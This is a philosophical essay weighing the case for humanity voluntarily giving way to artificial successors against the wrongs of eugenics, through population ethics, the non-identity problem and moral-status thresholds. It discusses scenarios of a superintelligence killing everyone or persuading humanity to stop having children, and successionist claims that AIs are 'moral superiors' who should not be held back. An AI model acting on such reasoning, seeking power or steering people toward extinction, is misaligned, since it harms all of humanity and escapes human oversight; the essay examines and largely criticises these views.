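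Wikler and Palmer answer that when parents choose before conception, no child exists yet, so they are choosing the healthier of two descriptions. Once they have a child, they love that child, illness included, and their earlier preference for a list of attributes doesn't lessen that love. This seems right about most parents, but it applies much less well to people who publicly make such judgements about others. When Holmes wrote of those who "sap the strength of the State", he was describing living people in Virginia's institutions who could, in principle, have read his opinion.

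The disability critique therefore identifies something the justice thesis leaves out. Sweden could compensate the people it had sterilized, but paying them did not by itself withdraw the opinion that they had been unfit to be parents. Successionists also make their comparisons in public, and they compare future beings with everyone now alive.

At first sight, succession through voluntary childlessness and a takeover that developers welcomed would share different wrongs with eugenics:

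| Candidate wrong | Voluntary childlessness, as Shiller describes it | Takeover that developers welcomed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people instead of treating them | Yes, for the whole species | Yes |
| Disregarding the variety of ideals | Perhaps: one standard decides which lives are better | Yes: the developers' ideals prevail |
| Violating reproductive freedom | No, if nobody presses anyone | Probably |
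| Direction by the state | No | Not necessarily: companies could act alone |
| Unjust burdens | Unclear: humans give something up and machines gain | Yes |
| Devaluing lives | Disputed | Probably |

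## Choosing better future beings over existing ones

Eugenicists wanted better people to be born in place of others, and Shiller wants better artificial minds to exist in place of future humans. Neither plan improves anyone already alive. This is the strongest similarity between eugenics and AI succession. The similarity alone doesn't show that they are wrong for the same reason, since parents who screen embryos also choose one future child over another.

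### Shiller's argument

One of Shiller's two assumptions about technology is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish. Such minds could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. He concedes that artificial consciousness is the most controversial part of this assumption. He argues briefly that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, engineers could build creatures that act just as people do, and it would then be hard to deny that these creatures have experiences.

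The other assumption is that designers could fairly easily leave out humanity's worst traits. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made their lives good. People therefore age and fall ill, want things they cannot have, and treat one another cruelly. Shiller thinks other intelligent beings need not share these flaws.

To these he adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we ought to make the lives of later generations much better whenever we would have to give up comparatively little, even if our choice changes which beings will exist. He supports it with a related principle that most people already accept, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which holds that we should not improve our own well-being if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if this also changes who will exist. In his example of global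 warming, a polluting economy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the people who later suffer from the heat would never have existed without that economy. It still seems wrong to enrich ourselves at their expense.

Shiller gives two reasons why anyone who accepts the principle about harm should also accept the one about benefit. The first is that the usual distinction between harming people and failing to help them is hard to apply when a choice determines who will exist. Such a choice cannot lower the well-being of any particular future person. It can only lead to a worse-off population instead of a better-off one, so a duty not to choose the worse-off population is hard to tell apart from a duty to choose the better-off one. The second is that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects in the far future. If only the bad effects counted, we could hardly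 adopt any policy, so the good ones must have some weight.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the happiness of future people could offset the harms that come with it without giving anyone a reason to pursue that happiness when there are no harms to offset.

Shiller compares his principle with Procreative Beneficence, Savulescu's rule that parents should select the child with the best prospects. Shiller argues that parents who follow this rule should choose an artificial child if it could expect a better life than a biological one, and that being made of silicon makes no moral difference. He could make most of his argument with Savulescu's principle, but he prefers his own because it covers all later generations as well as the next, and the benefits of a lasting utopia would keep accumulating.

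Savulescu would not have to accept this extension. In the later version he wrote with Guy Kahane, which Shiller also cites, the principle applies to couples who have decided to have a child, and it concerns the well-being a child can expect given its genes. Such couples will have a human child whichever embryo they choose. Giving up human children for artificial ones is a larger sacrifice, and it is an open question whether the principle also covers that choice.

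The final premise is that resources are finite. Humans need food, land, energy and materials, and the same resources could sustain artificial creatures more efficiently. Without this premise, there would be no reason for humans to disappear, since artificial creatures could live alongside them. With it, Shiller arrives at the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which he limits to voluntary means. He finds it about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, because life in the wild involves so much suffering. His reasoning therefore applies to any creature that uses resources on which another could live better.

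One alternative to replacing humans is to improve them. Medicine might cure disease and delay death, and genetic changes might reduce cruelty or despair. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build new lives without these faults than to remove them from a body that nobody designed for repair. Genes and environment interact in such complex ways that removing one fault may create a worse one. Even a perfected human would need a good deal of food and space.

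Shiller allows that sceptics may treat the paper as a reductio, an argument that discredits its own premises by leading to a conclusion they cannot accept. They would then have to reject at least one premise. He suggests they could deny that anyone can create artificial minds, or that anyone could ever know they had done so. He finds these doubts very reasonable, especially the second, but they don't answer the moral question, and a better understanding of minds might force sceptics to reconsider. They could also hold that humans have an irreplaceable value, although he thinks it would be ad hoc to say that this value is our naturalness. Or they could deny that we owe much to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

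### Two ways of counting

Suppose ten billion humans will live in the future, each with a lifetime well-being of 60, on a scale where 0 is a life with equal amounts of good and bad and 100 is the best possible life. The same resources could instead support ten billion artificial beings at 90. The switch would lower the well-being of each of the eight billion people now alive by 5 points, perhaps because they would miss having grandchildren.

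On the impersonal view, an outcome can be better because it contains better lives, whoever lives them. Replacement then adds 30 points for each of ten billion lives, or 300 billion in total, while people already alive lose 40 billion. The net gain is 260 billion, so replacement is better on this view.

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If people decide against replacement, the artificial beings never exist, so nobody is deprived of the better life. The 300 billion therefore doesn't count, which leaves only the loss of 40 billion.

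The impersonal result is sensitive to the figures. If the artificial beings turned out to feel nothing, their well-being would be zero. Replacement would therefore sacrifice 600 billion points of future human well-being, as well as the 40 billion, for only a chance of 900 billion. That chance would have to exceed 71 per cent for replacement to increase well-being on average. Shiller finds it reasonable to doubt that machines could feel, and someone who was only 60 per cent sure that they could would have to reject the exchange. Also, if medicine could raise the well-being of future humans from 60 to 86, the gain from replacing them would shrink to 40 billion and only equal the amount lost.

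The case for replacement also depends heavily on scarcity. If the world had room for both populations, the impersonal total would be highest with both, at 1,500 billion, and nobody would have a reason to end humanity.

### The same sum for a eugenic policy

In a hypothetical country, officials persuade 800,000 people to remain childless and encourage others to have larger families. A million children who would have lived at 60 points are never born, and a million different children live at 90 points. Each person who remains childless loses 5 points.

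| | Artificial replacement | Eugenic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lives that would have followed | 10 billion humans at 60 | 1 million children at 60 |
| Lives that follow instead | 10 billion artificial beings at 90 | 1 million other children at 90 |
| Cost to living people | 5 each for 8 billion | 5 each for 800,000 |
| Impersonal balance | 300 billion − 40 billion = +260 billion | 30 million − 4 million = +26 million |
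| Person-affecting balance | −40 billion | −4 million |

Torres and other critics are right that the two sums have the same form, and that anyone who thinks the impersonal balance settles the first case must accept that it would settle the second. But a costly climate policy also has this form, since living people give something up so that different, better-off people will live later. The form alone therefore cannot be what was wrong with eugenics, and the differences between these cases must lie in what the figures stand for or in what the sum leaves out.

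One difference is that eugenicists had no good evidence that the children they favoured would live so much better, while Shiller assumes that artificial lives would be better. That assumption is legitimate in a thought experiment, but anyone acting on his thesis would first have to show that it held for actual machines.

People like Carrie Buck also lost far more than 5 points. If forced sterilization took 50 points from each victim, the eugenic policy would lose 40 million points to gain 30 million, a net loss even on the impersonal view. But this defence of the victims is fragile, since a larger gain would reverse the result.

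The sum also doesn't reflect how the burden is distributed. If officials put all of it on 80,000 poor people, at 50 each, the total would still be 4 million. Buchanan and his colleagues located the wrong of eugenics in the unjust sharing of burdens, which the calculation doesn't measure. The worked example of artificial replacement spreads the burden evenly over everyone alive, but the arithmetic doesn't require that.

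### The non-identity problem

The person-affecting view gives a reason to reject both policies, since on this view they bring only losses. Its main difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. The problem is that it is hard to say whom a choice harms when the choice also determines which people will exist.

*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) illustrates the problem with two cases. In the first, a woman has decided to have a child, and the timing will determine whether she has a child with a moderately happy life or a different child with a very happy one. The better option requires no sacrifice from her. In the second, she is already pregnant, and a simple procedure would give that same child a very happy life instead of a moderately happy one. Almost everyone judges that she has a strong reason to choose the very happy life, and that it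 is about equally strong in both cases. Yet in the first case, the moderately happy child would have no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed.

Philosophers have tried to save the person-affecting view by restricting whose well-being counts, and Frick argues that each attempt fails. David Heyd would count only the generation that makes the decision, but then a future child's misery would be no reason against creating that child. Others count only people who actually come to exist. Suppose someone must create either J, who would suffer agony for 25 years, or K, who would suffer it for 50. If they create J, only J's suffering counts, so they should have created K. If they create K, they should have created J. Either choice is wrong, although creating J is plainly less bad. Ben Bradley describes, without endorsing, a view on which everyone's suffering counts, but happiness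 counts only for people who will exist whatever anyone decides. This view avoids that problem, but it gives a woman no reason to wait in order to have a happier child.

This helps Shiller's argument. A critic cannot dismiss the gain to artificial beings just because they would never have missed it, since the same reasoning would dismiss the woman's reason to wait and much of the case against warming the planet. The same point would also help a eugenicist who could truthfully say that the children of the favoured parents would be better off.

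### Whether happiness is a reason to create someone

Shiller relies both on the judgement that a happier child is better than a less happy one and on the thought that we should devote resources to creating happy lives. Many people doubt that a possible person's happiness is a reason to create that person, though they believe that misery would be a reason not to. Pummer calls this combination the Procreation Asymmetry in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*.

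Everyday judgements support the asymmetry. Couples who decide against having a child who would be happy do not seem to act against a strong moral reason. Frick quotes the economist and philosopher John Broome, who argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years and still found it intuitively appealing. Broome observes that people saved by safer roads go on to have descendants whose total well-being greatly exceeds their own, yet nobody includes those descendants when judging what road safety is worth.

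To explain why misery should count and happiness should not, Frick argues that our reasons to make a person happy depend on that person existing. He compares having children with making promises. We have no reason to make a promise merely because we could keep it, but we do have a reason not to make one we are sure to break. Similarly, a climber's need for oxygen is a reason not to climb Mount Everest without a mask, but owning an excellent mask is no reason to climb it. A climber who is going anyway and has both an old mask and a modern one should take the modern one.

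From this he derives what he calls the Selection Requirement. If I can create either a happier person or a different, less happy one, I have a reason to create the happier person "if I am to create a new person at all". The woman who has decided to have a child should therefore have the happier one. But if her choice is between a very happy child and no child, the requirement gives her no reason either way. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) presents the resulting theory as a middle way between narrow person-affecting views and views that simply add up well-being.

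If Frick is right, only part of Shiller's argument survives. The 900 billion points that artificial beings would enjoy are not in themselves a reason to create them, and neither is their more efficient use of resources. Suppose the land and energy needed for ten billion humans at 60 could support forty billion artificial beings at the same level. On a total view, the extra thirty billion lives would be an enormous gain, but on Frick's view their happiness is no reason to make the exchange.

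However, the Selection Requirement applies to choices like the one in the worked example, where one population or another will follow and people must choose which. If there will be a next generation in any case, and artificial beings count as persons, people have some reason to choose the happier population. Frick's theory therefore limits the Artificial Replacement Thesis to cases where a society has to choose between two kinds of successor, rather than refuting it. Most couples who want a baby don't face that choice, because they can have one while an engineer builds an artificial mind, unless resources are too scarce for both.

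Frick's theory shows that Shiller was too quick to say that a sceptic about obligations to the future must take an extreme view. Frick denies that happiness is a reason to create people, but he also thinks that we must give anyone we do create a life worth living, and he argues that these views are compatible with concern for humanity's long-term survival.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, call Frick's theory more plausible than earlier attempts but do not accept it as it stands. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes three conceptual errors to Frick's paper, including an equivocation between two kinds of distinction among reasons. Frick himself takes a more basic objection seriously. If a life full of suffering is bad for the person who lives it, and this is a reason not to create them, then a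 good life is good for the person who lives it, and it seems arbitrary that this is no reason to create them. The asymmetry matches what most people believe better than its rival does, but nobody has yet given it a foundation that most philosophers accept.

### Replaceable lives

More troublingly, the impersonal sum doesn't distinguish between people who never come to exist and people who die. Suppose somebody killed all eight billion living people painlessly in their sleep, depriving each of 35 points of remaining well-being. The total loss would be 280 billion points, still less than the gain of 300 billion.

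Peter Singer discussed this problem as "replaceability" in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He considered a farmer who painlessly kills a hen and raises another that lives just as well and would not otherwise have existed. Total pleasure stays the same, so someone who cares only about the total will find it hard to say what was wrong. Singer thought this reasoning might hold for animals with no awareness of themselves over time. He denied that it holds for persons, because they have plans and wishes about their own future that death would thwart. But he extended it to newborn infants, whom he did not regard as self-aware. He thought parents might be justified in killing an infant with haemophilia if they would then have another child with better prospects. Disability groups in Germany compared this with the Nazi killings, and organisers there cancelled lectures by him in 1989.

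Shiller's proposal respects Singer's distinction between persons and other beings. Everyone now alive would live out a full life, and only people who don't yet exist would be replaced. But the protection for the living comes from his condition that they must sacrifice little. This condition is separate from the impersonal sum and limits what anyone may do to increase it. A eugenicist could have adopted such a limit, and those who relied on persuasion alone sometimes did.

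Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, objects that utilitarians treat persons as fungible containers of value, meaning that one can be exchanged for another without loss, as banknotes can. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, makes the same point with a formula. It multiplies each being's well-being, *w*, by a weight, *c*, for how closely that being is connected to the person judging, and adds up the results. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, whereas a utilitarian gives everyone 1 and would therefore accept being replaced by any slightly happier being.

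Hendrycks thinks that reasonable weights lie between these extremes and depend on how much of a person's own pattern of memories, relationships and traits another being carries. In the worked example, replacement stops being worthwhile once people give the artificial beings less than about 71 per cent of the weight they give to future humans. This protects humanity less than it seems to, because his weights discount any trait that very many beings share, since such a trait does little to make anyone the individual they are. Merely being human would therefore add little weight. An artificial companion who had shared someone's life for decades might carry more of that person's pattern than a human stranger born two centuries later.

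Equal weights would also justify replacing the successors. If somebody could design beings with a well-being of 95, the beings at 90 should make room for them. On the simplest impersonal view, which adds up well-being however many lives it is spread across, even a happy population might have to give way to a far larger one with much worse lives. A thousand billion beings at 1 would have a total of 1,000 billion, more than the 900 billion of the artificial beings in the worked example. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Shiller doesn't commit to the simplest view. He could say that only the quality of lives matters, but the efficient use of resources would then matter less to his argument.

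### Keeping what already exists

Perhaps we have a reason to keep something valuable even when something better could replace it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for this in "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011, after his death. He thought that someone who values a painting or an old college values that particular thing, not merely the amount of value in it, and so has a reason to keep it even if destroying it would make room for something somewhat better. He accepted that this reason could be outweighed, and he made an exception for injustice, since nobody should preserve an unjust practice merely because it exists.

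Humanity, with its languages, families, crafts and jokes, is an existing thing of great value, and Cohen's argument suggests that a gain from 60 to 90 might not justify ending it. The argument applies to humanity as something that exists now and continues through future humans. It can't apply to those particular humans, because they don't exist yet.

Succession differs from eugenics here. Most eugenicists feared that the nation or the "race" was degenerating and wanted to preserve it by changing its members, while Shiller would end humanity. By Cohen's standard, succession would destroy more than eugenics tried to. But eugenics could also threaten an existing form of life. The German law of 1933 covered hereditary deafness, and deaf people have their own sign languages and communities, which depend on new generations of deaf people.

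Shiller considers the objection that humanity deserves protection for the sake of diversity, as pandas and blue whales do, and replies that small communities of humans could remain. He thinks that if the existence of a species is valuable in itself, a token number of humans is probably enough. He adds that humans have done great damage to natural diversity, and that designers could make artificial creatures more varied than people.

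A token population would preserve the species but much less of what people value about human life. A few thousand people could not maintain hundreds of languages or the range of music and scholarship that billions produce. They would also live at the discretion of far more capable beings. Torres writes in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that some transhumanists are indifferent to whether humans survive once posthumans arrive, citing Ben Goertzel's suggestion that "legacy humans" might persist. Torres expects this indifference to end in extinction too, because people would continue to use resources that their successors could use better. These transhumanists have not proposed that outcome, but Torres's prediction follows quite naturally from the premise about finite resources. Someone who accepts that premise needs to explain why it would not apply to the last few thousand humans.

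### What the living would lose

In the worked example, each living person lost 5 points. Samuel Scheffler gives reasons to think the loss could be much larger. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he discusses a world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody in this world dies early, but Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist may see little point in working on a cure that would take eighty years to find. Even pleasures that don't depend on the future might become less enjoyable. If he is right, people's interest in their own lives depends more than they realise on others being born after them.

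Torres quotes a later book in which Scheffler explains why. Valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and many of the things we value consist of human activities, such as singing, friendship and family celebrations. The end of humanity would take them all away at once.

In the worked example, the gain of 300 billion is 37.5 points for each living person. If people lost more than that from the prospect of extinction, replacement would lower even the impersonal sum. But the example covers only ten billion future lives, and Shiller has in mind a utopia that lasts for many generations. With ten times as many lives on each side, the gain would be 375 points for each living person, which is more than anyone could lose on a scale of 100. Replacement would then raise the sum however miserable the last humans were, and only Shiller's separate condition that the loss to living people be comparatively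 small would count against it. Scheffler's point therefore matters mainly for that condition. If the end of humanity would make living people's lives feel pointless, their loss is not comparatively small, and the Future Beneficence Principle doesn't apply.

Unlike Scheffler's last humans, Shiller's would have artificial progeny. Whether this makes up for the loss depends on what people want from the future. An artificial musician could learn a tradition of singing and pass it on, and a teacher might be glad to have such a pupil. Artificial beings could also complete a theory of physics. But they would have no use for most cures for human diseases, and a parent who hopes for grandchildren may not regard a machine as a substitute. If humanity declined gradually, people at the start might hardly notice a difference in their own lives, although those at the end would. No society has known that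 it would be the last, so nobody can say with confidence how people would react, and the figure of 5 is a guess, as any higher figure would be.

### If a superintelligence caused our extinction

Torres asks why it would be bad if an artificial superintelligence killed everyone on Earth. Nearly everybody agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be terrible, but they disagree about what else would be bad. To explain this disagreement, Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

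On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death involved in going extinct, so it would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose to have no children. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is itself bad, because it means the loss of future happiness, art or science, or of projects that earlier generations left to later ones. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, for example, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold such views condemn causing extinction violently.

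On further-loss views, it matters a great deal what the superintelligence is like. If it were conscious and lived well, it might supply much of the happiness whose loss Sidgwick would have regretted, and someone who cared only about total happiness could regard the outcome as a net gain despite the killing. If it felt nothing, the whole future would be lost. On equivalence views, the nature of the machine makes no difference to how bad the event is, because eight billion people would have died early and a happy successor would not make up for that. This is an advantage of equivalence views, since it seems perverse to offer the victims of a massacre their killers' happiness as consolation.

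Torres also imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by good arguments, that it is wrong to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. If the persuasion really were free of pressure, people who hold an equivalence view would presumably have no objection, because on that view the end of humanity is not bad if nobody suffers or dies early. Torres holds such a view, "with some qualifications", and so is in an awkward position as a critic of Shiller, whose proposal closely resembles the imagined case. Torres does have some sympathy for a further-loss view called "humanism", and in Truthdig urges readers to oppose every form of pro-extinctionism because our species should survive and flourish. But an objection to Shiller's voluntary version needs that extra commitment, or else a reason to doubt that the process would be as free and comfortable as he describes.

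The word "eugenics" can't supply the missing reason. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça asked what people should do if human extinction were already imminent and irreversible. They answered that it would be better to create artificial successors, who could preserve some of what is valuable in human beings, than to do nothing. In a footnote, Torres calls this sort of proposal "digital eugenics", a term borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objects that the label makes a position sound reprehensible from the start, without explaining what eugenics means in its various forms.

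Vilaça is right that this case is different. In eugenic replacement, one set of people comes into existence instead of another. If no more humans can be born whatever anyone does, artificial successors don't take anybody's place, and living people give up only the effort of building them. AI succession resembles eugenics in this respect only when humans could have continued and somebody prefers that they don't.

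### Three ways to discount existing people

Critics of both eugenics and succession often complain that supporters of these ideas sacrifice existing people for people who might exist in the future. This complaint can mean that supporters harm existing people, ignore their stake in the future, or count them as worth less.

Eugenics at its worst did all of these things. Surgeons harmed the people they sterilized. Officials ignored many of these people's wish to have children and descendants, and treated the future of the population as a matter for experts. In his opinion on Carrie Buck's case, Holmes counted people like her as worth less than the citizens who supposedly supported them. Milder forms of eugenics did not always harm anyone, but they could still rank people, as judges did in family contests at county fairs.

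Shiller avoids the harm if his conditions about force, early death and comfort hold. He also doesn't count living people as worth less, because in his reasoning a point of well-being matters equally whether a human or an artificial being enjoys it. He does believe that humans live worse lives than their successors would, but this doesn't mean he thinks humans matter less, just as a doctor doesn't think a patient matters less for being in pain.

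He is most open to criticism for how he treats living people's stake in the future. He finds it understandable that people want there always to be human beings, but he sees no weighty justification for this attachment and compares it with biases in favour of one's own sex or race. He thinks a fair judge should do their best to set it aside.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A racist preference is objectionable mainly because it leads people to treat others unjustly, and it deserves no weight when they decide how to treat others. A wish for human descendants need not lead to injustice. If Frick is right, artificial beings who never exist have no claim to be created, so nobody wrongs them by having a human child instead. The wish also resembles attachments that few people would call biases. For example, a speaker of a dying language may hope that someone will still speak it in a hundred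 years. Her hope seems to deserve some weight even if the children of her village could express themselves just as well in English.

A defender of Shiller can answer that he does count the living, since he includes any distress they feel about the end of humanity among the harms. But this treats their attachment only as a source of discomfort that good company might relieve. A pill that stopped the speaker of the dying language from minding would not give her what she wants, which is for the language to survive. If it dies, she loses something, even if she never finds out. If eight billion people's hopes for human descendants count in the same way, a comfortable old age among artificial companions would not make up for a large part of their loss.

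## Ranking human groups and ranking humanity as a whole

Eugenicists ranked some people above others and placed the burden of improving the population on the lower group, whereas supporters of AI succession compare all human beings with something that isn't human. Shiller's proposal doesn't favor any class, nation or family over another. He also belongs to the group that he thinks should make way, while Justice Holmes ran no risk of sterilization when he upheld Virginia's sterilization law.

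The clearest moral difference between eugenics and succession is that eugenics ranked some human groups below others, while succession ranks humanity as a whole below AI. Contempt for poor and disabled people and for racial minorities was a large part of what made eugenics wrong. But the difference may not last, because some of the reasons for thinking that artificial minds would be better than people are also reasons for thinking that some people are better than others.

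### Who benefits and at whose expense

Buchanan, Brock, Daniels and Wikler base their objection to eugenics on a question that Cavaliere quotes from their book: "who would benefit and at whose expenses?" Eugenics harmed the people whose genes were unwanted. In *From chance to choice*, a review of the book, Newson (2002) reports that Buchanan et al. think it isn't necessarily wrong to want future generations to have genes that help their lives go better, as long as people pursue this justly.

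In Shiller's voluntary version of succession, artificial beings benefit, while all living humans give up having human descendants. As under eugenics, the burden falls on those whose lives are judged to be worse, but Shiller makes that judgment about all humans.

Shiller would share the burden he recommends, which counts in his favour because people are usually more careful with sacrifices they will have to make themselves. But this is a weak safeguard, since someone who never wanted children gives up little by proposing that nobody have them, and the owner of a company that builds artificial minds might expect to profit.

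An equal burden isn't necessarily a just one. Suppose a village floods its valley to supply a distant city with water, and every household loses a house of the same value. The villagers have shared the loss fairly among themselves, but they may still have made an unfair bargain with the city. That depends on how badly the city needed the water and what the villagers received in return. Artificial beings who don't yet exist need nothing, and they could do little to repay people who had already died. Shiller could answer that people often make sacrifices for later generations who cannot repay them, as when they plant oaks. This is a good answer to the complaint about repayment, but it doesn't show that people must leave their inheritance to artificial beings when they could leave it to human ones.

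In practice the burden would also be unequal. The earlier example assumed that replacement would lower each living person's well-being by 5 points. An average loss of 5 could also mean that a fifth of the population lost 25 points each and everyone else lost nothing. People who had hoped for a large family would lose the most, and a seventy-year-old with grandchildren would already have had what a twenty-year-old was giving up. A society that noticed these inequalities could reduce them, perhaps by paying for the care of people who grew old without children. Negative eugenics did not allow for such a correction, because its supporters meant the burden to fall on a particular group.

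### Three scores

Richard Sutton has asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are, according to an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that other successionists believe AIs could become our "moral superiors" and that it would be wrong to hold them back. Sutton's question is about power, and a person can think that the most capable doctor should run a hospital without thinking that her life is worth more than a porter's. But superior intelligence could justify the end of humanity only if it made the lives of those who have it worth more.

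Suppose one person scores 50 on some measure of intelligence, another scores 70, and an AI scores 200. If a being's worth rises with its intelligence, the AI is worth more than either person, and the person who scores 70 is worth more than the person who scores 50.

If worth is exactly proportional to the score, six people at 50 are worth 300 in total and five people at 70 are worth 350. A rescuer who could reach only one of these groups should therefore save the five cleverer people and let the six drown. The rule would also lead to eugenics, including its ranking of human beings, because it implies that if resources are scarce and no artificial minds are available, people who would score 70 should be born instead of people who would score 50.

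Choosing a different trait doesn't help, since people also differ in creativity, self-control, kindness and the capacity for joy. The problem is the assumption that more of the trait always means more worth. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) discusses the closely related view that sacrificing someone is wrong in proportion to how much of a certain trait they have, and writes that he knows of "no one who holds such a view". Successionists who praise intelligence might also reject this view, but they would then need another explanation of why an AI's greater intelligence matters so much.

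### Equal status above a threshold

One explanation is that a trait matters to moral status only up to a point. A being has moral status if its interests count in their own right, and a higher status than another being if its interests count for more. Many philosophers think all persons have the same moral status even though some reason much better than others.

John Rawls tried to explain this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the idea of a range property. Floris (2023) defines this in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* as the property of having certain traits to a degree within a specific range. A being either has a range property or lacks it. Being inside a circle is an example, since all the points inside are equally inside, however close they are to the edge. Rawls's range property was moral personality, which requires the capacities to form and pursue a view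 of what makes life good and to understand and act on principles of justice. Andersson notes in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* that Rawls expected "the overwhelming majority of mankind" to qualify, so he must have meant the threshold to be low.

If the threshold is 40, the people who score 50 and 70 are equals, but so is the AI that scores 200, and nobody can argue that humanity should give way to it as a superior being. To rank the AI above both people without ranking one person above the other, a successionist needs a second threshold between 70 and 200.

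| Rule | The people at 50 and 70 | The person at 70 and the AI at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth proportional to score | Unequal | Unequal |
| One threshold, at 40 | Equal | Equal |
| Thresholds at 40 and 150 | Equal | Unequal |

Allen Buchanan doubts that there is any threshold above personhood. He defends the "moral equality assumption", which holds that all beings with the characteristics sufficient for personhood have the same moral status. In his view, someone whose ability to reason or to answer for their actions was greatly increased would be "an enhanced person", not a being of a higher kind. The philosopher David DeGrazia replied that greatly enhanced beings would have as much reason to place themselves above persons as persons have to place themselves above animals. *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2012) answers that DeGrazia has given no reason to disbelieve the moral equality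 assumption, since his comparison already presupposes that it is false.

Nicholas Agar, who defends liberal eugenics, disagrees with Buchanan. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) distinguishes strong from weak thresholds. Improvements above a strong threshold never affect moral status. Moderate improvements above a weak threshold don't either, but very large ones might. He compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in how well they speak Spanish, but someone far better than all of them belongs in another class. If all human persons fall within one class, they can be equals even though a much more capable being would rank above them.

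McMahan also takes this possibility seriously. He imagines "supra-persons", genetically enhanced beings who exceed us psychologically by more than we exceed the most advanced animals, and who live longer and better lives. Suppose killing one innocent ordinary person is permissible only if nothing else would save about a thousand others from being murdered. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons could also justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

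McMahan concedes to Buchanan that having more of our present abilities would probably not be enough for a higher status. But supra-persons might have new abilities, just as humans have abilities that no animal has. They might, for example, experience another individual's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He finds the view that all humans share the highest possible status "too congenial to be true", though he admits his speculations prove nothing.

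These arguments show that a second threshold is conceivable, but not that an AI would cross it. A successionist would have to identify the new ability and explain why it matters. Agar thinks we should expect to fail at this, because anyone who properly understood the higher form of reasoning would already be capable of it. He suggests that we could instead defer to more intelligent beings, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1. But an AI that claimed a higher status would be judging its own case, and the claim would suit the AI at least as well as human equality suits us.

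Successionists also can't use the best explanations of human equality to justify a second threshold. Critics object that if reasoning or a sense of justice is valuable enough to give people their status, having more of it should be more valuable still. Andersson replies on Rawls's behalf that Rawls's account concerns only distributive justice, meaning fair terms for people who cooperate. For that purpose, what matters is whether someone can take part. Andersson adds that people's differences in ability depend on factors for which they deserve neither credit nor blame. An AI that could cooperate would therefore be owed fair terms too, but its score of 200 would not entitle it to better ones. The score would depend on its designers and training, for which it would deserve no more credit than a person does for their genes.

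In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) defends the range property through what he calls opacity respect. Once people are capable enough to count as agents, he argues, respecting them requires us not to measure how capable they are. Anyone who accepts this for humans has no obvious reason to start measuring when an artificial agent appears.

Thresholds also leave some people out. McMahan discusses humans whose mental capacities and potential are no greater than those of the most advanced animals. If one of them scored 20, a threshold of 40 would rank that person below other humans, and lowering it to 20 would include some animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the conviction that such a person must never be used for dangerous experiments. Eva Kittay, for example, thinks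 no argument should persuade us to abandon it, while Singer gives such convictions no special authority. A successionist who relies on a threshold would have to take a position on this question, which eugenicists answered disastrously.

Even if an AI could have a higher status than humans, that would not mean anyone should create one. Agar argues that beings with a higher status would be "especially morally needy", since their needs should take precedence over ours. Nobody is obliged to create such needs, and we can avoid them by not creating those beings. His argument is persuasive because a high status protects only beings that exist.

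### Comparing kinds

Successionists could try comparing kinds instead of individuals. They would say that artificial minds as a kind rank above humanity as a kind, and that this implies nothing about how any two people rank against each other. We sometimes judge groups this way, as when we call one orchestra better than another even though it has a worse oboist.

But something has to make one kind better than the other. If it is the average score, any two groups of people with different averages could also be ranked, such as the inhabitants of two towns. Galton ranked races in much the same way. A successionist would need to explain why we should compare species but not nations. Artificial minds would have no biological species, so it would also be hard to say where one kind ends and another begins. McMahan finds it odd to suppose that we might need a biologist to tell us a being's moral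 status.

Perhaps each being's status depends on what is normal for its kind. Philosophers usually make this claim to protect people with severe cognitive disabilities, who would share the status of other humans because humans normally develop the ability to reason. It would also give successionists the result they want, since the people at 50 and 70 would be equals and the AI would rank above them. However, a faulty AI that scored only 45 would also rank above the person at 70, just because other AIs are cleverer. This is hard to accept, especially for Shiller, who treats loyalty to our own species as a bias like those in favour of one's own sex or race.

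### Better lives instead of better beings

Shiller avoids the trait argument more successfully, because he compares how well lives go and not what beings are worth.

Suppose the three scores measure well-being instead of intelligence, on a scale with no upper limit. The person at 70 then has a better life than the person at 50, but isn't worth more. If both have a headache, relieving one is as important as relieving the other. Many people would even say that the person at 50 has a stronger claim to help because they are worse off. Concern for well-being can therefore favour those with the lowest scores, which a ranking of worth would not do.

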